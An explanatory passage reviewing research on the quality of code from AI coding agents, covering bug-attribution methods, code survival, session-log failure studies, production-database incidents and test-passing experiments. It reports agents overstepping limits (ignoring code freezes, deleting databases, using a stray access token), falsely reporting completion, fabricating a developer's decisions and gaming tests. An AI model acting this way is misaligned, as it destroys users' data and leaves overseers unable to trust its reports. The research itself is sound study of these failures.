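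In the example of the subscription that wrongly renews after 30 days, an agent could add the line `renewal = start + timedelta(days=30)` in January, and a developer could rename the variable to `next_payment` in March. If someone then replaces the calculation in April, with the commit message "fix renewal date in February", SZZ finds that fix and traces the replaced line to the last commit that changed it, which is the March rename. It therefore attributes the agent's bug to the developer who renamed the variable.

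Each step can fail. Step 1 can include a commit that fixed no bug because its message says "fix typo in readme", and miss a repair with the message "handle short months". Rahman and colleagues review these problems in their second study and cite research in which keyword searches for bug fixes had 36% false positives. In step 2, a fix that only adds lines, such as a missing check for zero, leaves no old line to trace. Up to 15% of bug fixes also contain unrelated changes, and SZZ traces those lines too. Changing the method used to compare two versions of a file also changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug-fixing commits.

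Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a ready-made version of SZZ. In earlier testing, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug (its precision), and it flagged 67% of the commits that had introduced one (its recall).

Errors of this size can hide a real difference. Suppose 10% of human requests and 15% of agent requests introduce a bug. A tool with that precision and recall on the human requests would flag about 17% of them. If it made mistakes at the same rates on the agent requests, it would flag about 20% of those. Agents would appear only 16% more likely to introduce a bug, when they are actually 50% more likely.

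Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' result is mildly reassuring. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from coding agents with 2,275 from humans in the same popular Python projects. They divided the time each project had used agents into four equal periods and sampled equally from both groups in each. The share of requests with at least one bug-inducing commit was lower for agents in all four periods, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, and even then it was negligible. The two groups changed similar numbers of lines, so the size of the changes is unlikely to explain the result.

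The study therefore gives no sign that agents introduce more bugs, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference. A gap like the one in the example would usually not be statistically significant in any single period. Agents' bug-inducing rate also fell between the second and third periods. The researchers suggest that reviewers had become more familiar with agents or that the agents had improved. A simpler possibility is that bugs in later pull requests had less time to surface before data collection ended on 20 November 2025.

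### Follow-up fixes and reverts

Another approach is to look for a fix soon after each merge and read both changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched AIDev for later pull requests that were classed there as fixes, were merged in the same repository within 30 days, and edited at least one of the same files. This produced many false leads, because two changes to a busy file are often unrelated. Two of the researchers therefore labelled a sample by hand, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled the rest. A researcher checked 60 pairs that the model had labelled as direct fixes and agreed on 54.

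Over the same period, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges led to a verified fix, or about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merges for agents. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

This is more direct evidence than SZZ provides, but it covers few agents. The human data ended on 28 June 2025 and each merge needed 30 days of follow-up, so the comparison stops at the end of May, about two weeks after OpenAI released Codex on 16 May. Cursor contributed only four merges, and Copilot had no verified fixes. The ratio of 1.62 must therefore come largely from Devin and the first two weeks of Codex. The method also misses fixes that developers make without a pull request. If people often correct their own work that way,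 human code will appear to need fewer fixes than it does.

In the larger sample of agent merges without a human comparison, the agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes, and people opened 27.4%. For human merges, people opened 89.1% of the fixes. Human authors usually learn something about the code while repairing it. When an agent both writes and repairs a change, the team may have no one who understands it well enough to review the next change to it.

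Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change. Within 90 days, the revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. A revert is a stronger sign of trouble than an ordinary edit, but some of these reverts may have undone a different change to the same file, because Kraishan identified them from the messages of commits to the file that each pull request had changed most.

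The groups also came from different projects. Kraishan drew the human requests from 810 repositories where agents had also been active. Those repositories had only 9,750 agent requests, but the revert figure for Codex alone covers 17,756 requests. Many of the Codex requests must therefore have come from projects with no human requests in the comparison, and those projects may revert changes less often.

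Kraishan also measured churn, the amount of later rework, as follow-up commits per 100 changed lines. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but this measure also depends on the size of the pull request. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human pull request changed 52, so both rates work out to roughly two or three follow-up commits per pull request.

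### How long agent code survives

Survival studies track individual lines of code from when a maintainer merges them until a later commit changes or deletes them. Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, so how long they will last is unknown. Survival analysis, a method from medical research, can include these lines without treating them as permanent.

The hazard at a given moment is the rate at which developers and agents change lines that have survived until then. The hazard ratio compares two groups:

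hazard ratio = hazard of agent lines ÷ hazard of human lines

A hazard ratio of 0.83 means that if developers change 100 of every 10,000 still-unchanged human-written lines in a given week, they change about 83 of every 10,000 still-unchanged agent-written lines. A ratio above 1 would mean that agent-written lines change sooner. If the ratio stays constant over time, the share of agent-written lines still unchanged at any point equals the share of human-written lines still unchanged, raised to the power of the ratio.

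Rahman and colleagues' first study followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories until the end of 2025, at least five months for each line. Their model compared agent and human lines only within the same repository and adjusted for the size of the pull request. The hazard ratio for changes to agent lines, relative to human lines, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). By the end, someone had changed 34.5% of human lines and 28.0% of agent lines. A constant hazard ratio of 0.83 would predict 29.6% for agent lines (1 − 0.655^0.83), which is close to the observed figure, although the ratio was not constant.

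The result depends on giving every pull request the same weight. Rahman and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an invented repository that has 100 human requests. One of them adds 10,000 lines, and someone reformats them all a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody ever touches. Now add 100 agent requests of ten lines each, and suppose that later commits rewrite five of them completely:

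| Share of code changed later | People | Agents | Whose code looks less stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts equally | 91% (10,000 of 10,990 lines) | 5% (50 of 1,000 lines) | People's |
| Every pull request counts equally | 1% (1 of 100 requests) | 5% (5 of 100 requests) | Agents' |

Counting lines gives the share of all new code that someone later changed, but one huge pull request can determine that figure. Counting each pull request equally instead shows what happens to a typical contribution. In the real data, the hazard ratio was 0.91 when every line counted equally (interval 0.69 to 1.20), which is not a significant difference. Neither weighting showed agent code changing sooner than human code.

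The advantage also took time to appear. The hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days and fell to 0.65 only after 90 days. The advantage came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code lasted about as long as people's.

For their second study, the team repeated the comparison in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves and what counts as a change. For Copilot and the other agents that work under a developer's supervision, these choices altered the size of the difference but almost never its direction. The results for Devin were much less stable. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 versions showed its code changing sooner than people's, but these treated every line as separate evidence, even though a single commit can reformat thousands of lines. When the researchers allowed for this by grouping the lines of each repository, only three of the 22 still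 showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

Survival is a weak measure of code quality. A developer may change a good line to add a feature, and a buggy line may remain unchanged because nobody has noticed the bug. The share of later changes that were repairs matters more for code review.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, used a dataset other than AIDev and separated repairs from other changes. They followed lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. The overall rate of change did not differ significantly between agent and human lines (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). However, agent lines had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes, nearly all of which were bug fixes (interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

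This result relies on sorting commits by purpose, mostly from their messages, and the sorting method alone can create differences. In Rahman and colleagues' first study, the keyword list for preventive work, such as tests and security, included "auth". When they let keywords match parts of words, the preventive share of changes to agent code rose from 3.9% to 29.7%, because "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", the credit line that agents add to commits. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed well with one researcher's labels on 100 commits, so an error that large is unlikely there. Still, when Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data in the second study, the finding about corrective changes depended on which classifier they used.

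Differences in commit messages may also bias the comparison. Agents made nearly half of the later changes to agent lines in Xia and Miller's data. If agents write clearer commit messages than people do, a larger share of the repairs to agent code will be clearly labeled. This is consistent with Rahman and colleagues' data, in which 10.6% of commits that changed agent code matched no category, compared with 15.9% of those that changed human code.

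### Why the studies disagree

Popescu and colleagues' study, published in April 2026, is the clearest exception to the finding that agent code lasts as long as human code. They sampled 1,560 commits from people and 1,560 from each of five agents, all from merged pull requests, and checked them after three days, one week and three weeks. Each time, human commits were more likely than any agent's to have all their added lines intact. Agent commits also had higher churn.

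| Study | Outcome | Time followed | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Requests that SZZ links to a later fix | Until November 2025 | Equal or slightly better |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified follow-up fix | 30 days | Worse |
| Kraishan | Revert | 90 days | Codex better, Devin worse, the rest equal |
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to a line | At least 5 months | Equal or better |
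| Xia and Miller | Any change to a line | Up to 13 months | Equal |
| Xia and Miller | Bug fix that changes a line | Up to 13 months | Worse |
| Popescu and colleagues | Commit with all its lines intact | 3 days to 3 weeks | Slightly worse |

Popescu and colleagues found only small differences in line survival between human and agent commits. The differences ranged from −0.05 to −0.14 on a scale where 0 means no difference and −1 means that every human commit did better than every agent commit. With samples this large, even small gaps are statistically significant.

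Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a long commit has more chances to lose a line than a short one. The median pull request in the study was 60 lines for humans and 376 for Claude Code. If each line independently had a 99% chance of surviving, a 60-line commit would stay intact 55% of the time and a 376-line commit only 2%. Real lines tend to change together, so the true effect is weaker. Length also can't explain the result for Codex, whose pull requests were about as long as those of humans.

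Churn rates also depend on where measurement starts. Popescu and colleagues measured from the first commit that contained the agent's attempt (for Copilot, usually the second in the pull request, because its first is a placeholder), so their churn may include corrections that reviewers asked for before merging. The other studies measured from the merge, after reviewers had dealt with such problems. If Popescu and colleagues' figures do include those corrections, a higher rate of early rework would mean that reviewers were catching problems, though fixing them took time.

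Short follow-up alone doesn't explain the conflicting findings. Three weeks is too short to show the advantage that Rahman and colleagues found later, but they found no disadvantage in the first two weeks.

Differences between repositories probably account for more of the gap between agent and human code. Popescu and colleagues balanced their sample by popularity but did not compare agents and people within the same project. A hobbyist who starts a project with an agent may rewrite half of it over a weekend, while a merged line in a mature library may go unchanged for years. Xia and Miller found that the gap varied enormously from one project to another, and that almost none of this variation appeared to be due to chance. An average across projects therefore depends heavily on which projects are included.

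Task selection is harder to rule out. People may give agents routine work that would have been safe whoever did it. When Rahman and colleagues compared only pull requests of the same type in the same repository, such as bug fixes, the hazard ratio rose only from 0.83 to 0.87, so the type of task explains little of the difference. Adjusting for the age and recent history of the files moved the ratio to 0.88. Two bug fixes can still differ greatly in difficulty, however, and no study here measured that.

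All of this evidence is also old by the standards of the field. AIDev ends in August 2025, Popescu and colleagues' sample covers that summer, and only Xia and Miller's data reach into 2026, ending in May. One result suggests the date matters. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.95 over the whole period but 0.61 among requests merged after mid-May 2025, though only 133 of its requests remained in that subset. Devin may have improved, or its users may have learned which tasks to give it. Either way, the results for early 2025 are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

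The agent code of 2025 seems more likely than not to have had moderately more bugs than human code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found fixes roughly one and a half times as often for agent code as for human code. So did Xia and Miller, who used a different dataset and a different way of identifying fixes. The SZZ study suggests the opposite, but its errors are large enough to hide a difference of that size. None of the studies supports the claims that projects soon throw agent code away or that it is generally sturdier than human code.

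### Which merged changes need repair

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for signs, visible at merge time, that an agent's pull request would later need a fix. Across all projects, the requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. When requests were compared within the same project, with the number of files held constant, the pattern reversed. A request with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix.

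Both patterns can be true if projects that review lightly tend to have more fixes, while reviewers within each project put most of their effort into the difficult changes. The number of commits was a stronger predictor. Within a project, a request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a fix. An agent change that took many rounds of correction therefore deserves a fresh review before the merge, even if the last round passed every test.

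In their first study, Rahman and colleagues trained models to predict which files from agents' pull requests would change again. A simple model that used only a file's size and recent changes did better than models that used the code itself. A change isn't necessarily a repair, so these predictions help more with planning than with finding bugs. The result still suggests that frequent changes to a file are a better reason for extra attention than anything distinctive in the agent's style.

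Xia and Miller found that in projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was ten percentage points higher, agent-written lines changed about 6% faster relative to human-written lines. The effect was barely significant and covered all changes, not just bug fixes. The six project characteristics in their model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also be younger or less careful in other ways, so this association is not an estimate of how many bugs a review would have caught.

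## Evidence from session logs and incident reports

A session log records the developer's messages, the agent's replies and its tool calls, such as file edits and shell commands, in the order they happened. A diff contains only the changes that remain when the work is finished, so it leaves out what the developer asked for, which commands the agent ran and what the agent reported afterwards.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had chosen to publish their logs through a tool called Entire. Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit. Developers decided not to commit most of the rest, so it never appeared in a diff, and studies that start from the merge miss it. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in about half of all turns,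 while the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3%.

The logs also show who wrote each line, which commit histories rarely do. A static analyser found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits where the agent had written at least 99% of the code, 0.15 where the developer and the agent had shared the writing, and 0.12 where the developer had written everything. This doesn't prove that shared writing makes code safer, because developers may give agents more of the work on projects where security matters less.

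### Finding failures through pushback

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what goes wrong in these sessions. It combines 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had exported with SpecStory, another logging tool. The 20,574 sessions came from 1,639 repositories and date from September 2024 to April 2026.

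Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed candidates with supporting quotations. A second pass removed candidates that the quotations didn't support, reducing the total from 29,896 to 16,118. The most common reason for removal was that the agent might have done the supposedly missing step outside the visible log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

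The model then labelled each episode. On 100 episodes that experts had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 84% of the time for the form of the failure, but only 64% for how much damage the failure did.

| Form of failure | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| False completion report | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
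| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreach | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes had more than one label. The percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to break an instruction in a given session.

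The measured failure rate of agents depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that held up the work and found about five episodes per 100 developer messages on the command line, though one episode can span several messages. Baumann and colleagues included every correction, however small, and found pushback after 46% of prompts.

### The seven forms and their human versions

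Tang and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their data can't show that agents fail in any of these ways more often than people do. Any claim about what a human colleague would do in the same situation is a judgement.

Constraint violations were the most common form. One developer asked for a minimal SQL change to allow empty values in a column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Other agents marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required, even after repeated objections. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a more damaging case from a GitHub issue. A developer had told the agent to add new code and leave all existing code alone. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then falsely reported that it had reverted the file.

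People ignore instructions too, but usually for a reason a colleague can ask about, such as disagreement or forgetfulness. For 73.7% of the constraint violations, the most specific cause Tang and colleagues could find was that the agent had not followed a clear instruction. These failures are also hard to see in review. In the GitHub case, the diff would include the edited configuration file but not the instruction to leave it alone, so a reviewer who hadn't read the session would have had no reason to object. Breaking an instruction about how to work, such as one to wait for approval, leaves no trace in the diff.

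Overreach means doing more than the developer asked. In one case, a developer asked why one slide in a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the document to 4:3, when the developer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape. Human developers overreach too, for example by tidying up six other files while fixing one bug. Code review catches this fairly well, because the extra files appear in the diff and look out of place. People are less likely to treat a question as an order, though a nervous junior developer might.

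In 44.1% of the misread requests, the developer had left out important information. One asked whether a web page could have pagination, and the agent built infinite scrolling, so the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. A human colleague could easily make the same mistake, but would often ask first. Since agents rarely ask, they may misread requests more often than people do. The resulting code can be correct, so a reviewer can notice the misreading only if they know what the developer wanted.

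The comparison with human developers is least reassuring for false completion reports. In one case, a developer asked an agent to check every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. When the developer tried the feature, it immediately gave an error because the database lacked a column that the code needed. In 27.6% of the false reports, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

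Human developers also say work is finished when it isn't, but they tend to hedge when they haven't checked, and a person who repeatedly invents test results loses the team's trust. An agent can write the same confident summary whether or not it ran anything, so a reviewer can't tell from its tone whether the work was checked.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) compares agents' claims with the evidence in the log, whether or not anyone complained, so it can catch false reports that developers believed. Counting only developers' objections would miss these. An AI judge found severe cases of overstated success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. In one, the agent was supposed to interview the developer about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each, recorded the choices as the developer's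 decisions and committed the file. People have forged records before, but forging someone's decisions and then presenting them to that same person is much stranger, and comes close to a failure with no human counterpart.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) examined runs of command-line agents and found that in 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated success, starting at the point where recovery had become impossible. Agents can also report false success in good faith. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes an outdated project document that led agents to run a test command that appeared to succeed but ran no tests. A reviewer can catch this by checking how many tests ran, which the command's output normally includes.

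Faulty implementations are ordinary bugs. When asked for more thorough tests of a function that interprets years, an agent added a test that expected 1961. The function correctly followed its own rule and returned 1936. Human developers write wrong tests in the same way, and the failing test exposed the mistake immediately.

A wrong diagnosis also has an obvious human equivalent, the knowledge-based mistake in Reason's scheme. When warnings in certain source files stopped a website from building, an agent replied that those files didn't exist in the project and blamed outdated settings. The next build failed on the same files. In 41.0% of such episodes, the agent had acted before it knew enough about the project. A reviewer can miss that a neat fix addresses the wrong problem, since the diff may contain no sign of the real one.

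Correcting an agent's diagnosis is often not enough to get a working fix. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), researchers took failed agent runs and corrected the important false claims in the agents' reasoning. Among runs with a single such claim, correcting it led the agent to solve the task in only 12 of 80. The code therefore needs a fresh review even when the agent has accepted that it was wrong about the cause.

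Malformed commands were the rarest form of failure. One agent joined two commands with `&&` in a version of PowerShell that doesn't support it. People often make this mistake too, and it seldom matters for review because the error appears immediately. Agents fixed about a fifth of the visibly resolved cases without being told. When two consecutive sessions in a repository both had problems, a malformed command in the second was about four times as likely as usual if the first had one. A developer who has hit the error once will probably remember it, but an agent may start the next session with no record of it.

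### What the failures cost

In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent helping with passwordless login changed the cloud configuration and destroyed existing user accounts, and its next plan would have deleted them again. Other agents rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work, or completed a release without confirmation.

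The figure of 11 is imprecise because the model agreed with the experts less on severity than on any other label. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, hard-to-reverse damage remained below 2% of episodes. Such damage therefore still appears rare, but 2% of the full dataset would be more than 300 episodes.

Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after explicit pushback in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Agents may notice their own mistakes more often than the last figure suggests, because the study found episodes by looking for pushback and so left out any mistake that an agent corrected before the developer objected. Some of the problems in the other 90.7% may also have been fixed, since people are more likely to report a failure than to come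 back and confirm a fix.

The low damage figures depend on developers checking the agent's work. A false report that wastes five minutes when the developer tests the feature immediately could do much more damage if they merge the code without testing it.

### Editors, command lines and the trend over time

In an editor such as Cursor, the developer usually has the code on screen while the agent works. Command-line agents such as Claude Code more often receive a larger task and carry it out alone. Constraint violations made up almost half of the failures on the command line, compared with a third in editors. Faulty implementations made up nearly three times as large a share of failures in editors as on the command line.

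This doesn't mean that command-line agents break instructions more often. Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per developer message and command-line sessions had 0.051. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives rough figures per 1,000 messages:

| Episodes per 1,000 developer messages | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 43 | 25 |
| False completion report | 27 | 14 |
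| Faulty implementation | 30 | 4 |

Every form in this table is less common per message on the command line, even though one message there may start far more work. The gap is widest for faulty implementations. Command-line agents may write better code or get easier tasks, but the gap may also be partly due to bugs that developers hadn't noticed yet because they didn't watch the code appear.

Damage spread further on the command line than in editors. On the command line, 31.0% of damaging episodes affected the wider project, such as its Git history, and 7.8% affected outside systems. In editors, the figures were 12.7% and 1.6%. A reviewer who reads only the diff will miss most damage to outside systems.

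From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of failures per message fell. Faulty implementations, wrong diagnoses and overreach made up a smaller share of the failures, while constraint violations and false completion reports made up a larger share. A type of failure can become less frequent even as its share rises. Suppose 1,000 messages used to produce 150 failures, including 45 constraint violations, and now produce 60, including 27. There are fewer constraint violations than before, but their share of all failures has risen from 30% to 45%.

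The fitted trend shows failures per message falling by about 0.12 over the whole period, which is large compared with the average rates. Some of that drop may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, which have fewer failures per message. The share of constraint violations rose in both editor and command-line sessions. The evidence for a rise in false reports is weaker, because the rise was not statistically significant in either setting alone.

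Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards what is easy to measure, such as passing tests, more than it rewards following instructions or reporting honestly. That would explain the pattern, but so would a change in how developers work. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Developers who read less code will complain less about bugs and relatively more about problems they can see without reading it, such as violated instructions and features that don't work.

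### What the logs miss

The study finds failures through developers' pushback, so it misses bad lines that a developer fixes without comment. This affects small coding errors more than violated instructions, which people tend to complain about, so the true share of faulty implementations is probably higher than 17.8%. The study also misses failures that surface late. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a session that would have looked successful, in which an agent set up an expensive cloud database for a development project without any warning. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, when the project should have cost about $30.

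SWE-chat also misses some of the worst sessions, because a developer who abandons the agent's work entirely never commits the log. The people who publish their logs are also unusual. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company that makes the logging tool. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026 with 13 million sessions, whereas Tang and colleagues had only 366 sessions they could identify as Copilot's. Private company code, where rules and review are often stricter, is hardly represented.

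The lack of a human comparison group will be difficult to fix. A comparison would require complete records of developers handing similar tasks to colleagues, including every misunderstanding and every claim that the work was done. Without those records, the logs can show how agents fail but not whether a new hire would have done better.

### When the damage is to live systems

Incident reports have the opposite bias to session logs, because people write them when something has gone badly wrong. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and rated 326 of them (60%) high or critical in severity. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which covers 207 incidents and exploits involving file systems, found that 40% of the cases with a known outcome were at least partly unrecoverable. These figures are consistent with the 0.07% from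 the session logs, because they cover only cases that people thought worth reporting. They are useful for learning how serious damage happens rather than how often.

The best-known case is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may make changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent changed the live system anyway and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. SFist (2025) reports that it had also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before implementing them. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists a public post in which Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

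The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and that rollback restored the data. The AI Incident Database also lists fabricated test results and fake data. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked", which press reports emphasized, is poor evidence of the cause because the same system had just given a false account of the rollback.

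The deletion was a constraint violation, and the claim about the rollback was a false report. Human engineers have deleted production databases too, so neither is new. A diff review could not have caught the deletion, because the command changed data and need not have changed any code. Lemkin's instruction to show changes first was the right kind of check, but it relied on the agent to follow it.

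The second case is easier to trace because the developer, Alexey Grigorev, published a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). In February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes resources to match a written configuration and records what it has created in a state file. To save $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the configuration that already ran DataTalks.Club's course platform, although the agent had recommended keeping the two separate.

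Grigorev had just changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then proposed to clean up with `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let it run.

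The command deleted the database that held two and a half years of student submissions, its automatic backups, and the network and servers around it. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

| Step | Visible in a diff? | Where a person could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites share one configuration | Yes | The configuration files, or the agent's advice |
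| The new laptop has no state file | No | Terraform's preview, which listed a whole environment to create |
| The agent replaces the state file with the old one | No | The log of the agent's commands |
| The agent switches to `terraform destroy` | No | The agent's message, and a preview of what it would delete |
| Nothing protects the database from deletion | Yes, if the reviewer looks for missing settings | The configuration files |

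A good reviewer could have objected to the shared configuration and the missing protection before the session began, but the mistakes that directly caused the deletion happened between commands. Terraform can list what it is about to destroy, and anyone who read that list would have seen the production database on it. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

Grigorev's case also fits none of the seven forms neatly. The agent deleted far more than he had asked, apparently because it was wrong about what the state file contained. It announced the command beforehand, and correctly said it had deleted the database when he asked where it was. A tired human engineer could have made the same mistake. The difference was that Grigorev had handed over the planning, checking and execution together, so no second person looked at any of them.

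A third incident followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups in a single call to the hosting provider, causing a 30-hour outage. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), the agent had run into a login problem while working in a test environment and used an access token it found in an unrelated file. The deletion changed no code, but if that file was in the repository, a reviewer could have objected to the token when someone first added it.

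Without a diff, a developer may turn first to the agent's own report. Kaya and colleagues tested how reliable such reports are by giving six small open-weight models hazardous tasks on nine database systems and measuring the actual damage. In at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, the agent gave no usable explanation of it, usually because it ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write omitted or denied the change. Larger models may do better, but a log that the database or shell keeps automatically is safer evidence of what happened.

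## Experiments on agents and their tests

Session logs and project histories record ordinary work, where nobody knows in advance exactly what correct code would do. In an experiment, researchers can set the task and check the result against tests the agent never saw. They can then study how much a team should trust an agent's change because its tests pass.

A passing test suite is good evidence that code is correct only if wrong code rarely passes it. Suppose that 70% of finished changes are correct and pass, and that 20% of the wrong ones also pass. Then 92% of the changes that pass are correct (0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20)). Now suppose the author keeps revising wrong changes to make the tests pass, fixing only what the tests check, and 90% of the wrong changes end up passing. A change that passes then has a 72% chance of being correct, barely above the 70% chance before anyone ran the tests.

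These figures are invented, but agents work more like the second author. They run the visible tests after each edit, they usually stop once everything passes, and their training has probably rewarded passing tests. They can often edit the tests too.

Wrong code can pass tests for different reasons. An author who overfits in good faith tries to build the whole program but focuses on the parts where visible tests give feedback, while one who games the tests skips the task. An agent fabricates a dependency when it can't obtain a component and writes a stand-in, so the tests run against the stand-in instead of the real component. Held-out tests can expose overfitting and gaming, but they may pass against a stand-in unless someone runs them with the real component installed.

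### Single features and combined ones

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 programs from written specifications. The programs ranged in size from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). Tasks averaged 59 visible tests, which checked features one at a time, and 93 held-out tests, which mostly combined them. In the database task, visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test could ask for all three in one query. The specification required such combinations, and the reference programs passed both sets of tests.

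The measure is a subtraction:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

| Program | Visible | Held-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, a genuine attempt | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler, stored answers in place of compiling | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database whose features don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler that an agent wrote under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

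The top two rows come from the same run. A search program kept the attempt with the best visible score, so it discarded a half-working compiler in favour of one that compiled nothing. A developer who asks an agent for five attempts and merges the one that passes the most tests could make the same mistake.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad because deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected. Far more often, the features worked alone but not together, or the agent had missed edge cases. Combined features are also harder to get right, so an honest novice programmer would probably leave a gap too.

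The supervised compiler shows how much the result depends on the tests. It had passed a standard collection of more than 900 C programs, all valid. Almost all of its failures on held-out tests came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passed three values to a function that takes two. Neither the agent nor the supervisor had been using tests that checked whether the compiler rejected such programs.

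The gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile (the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded) rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though, so a small program isn't necessarily safe. The main agents ran GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. More capable models had smaller gaps, so the agents of late 2026 may do better.

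Showing the agents more tests had mixed results. When they could see tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but that task had only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

More rounds of revision didn't reliably help either. In the team's earlier experiments on speeding up code, the gap between apparent and real success grew from 26.4 points after 10 rounds to 57.8 after 100. When the agent was asked to check its own history for gaming each time its score improved, the rate of gaming fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

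### When honest work cannot pass

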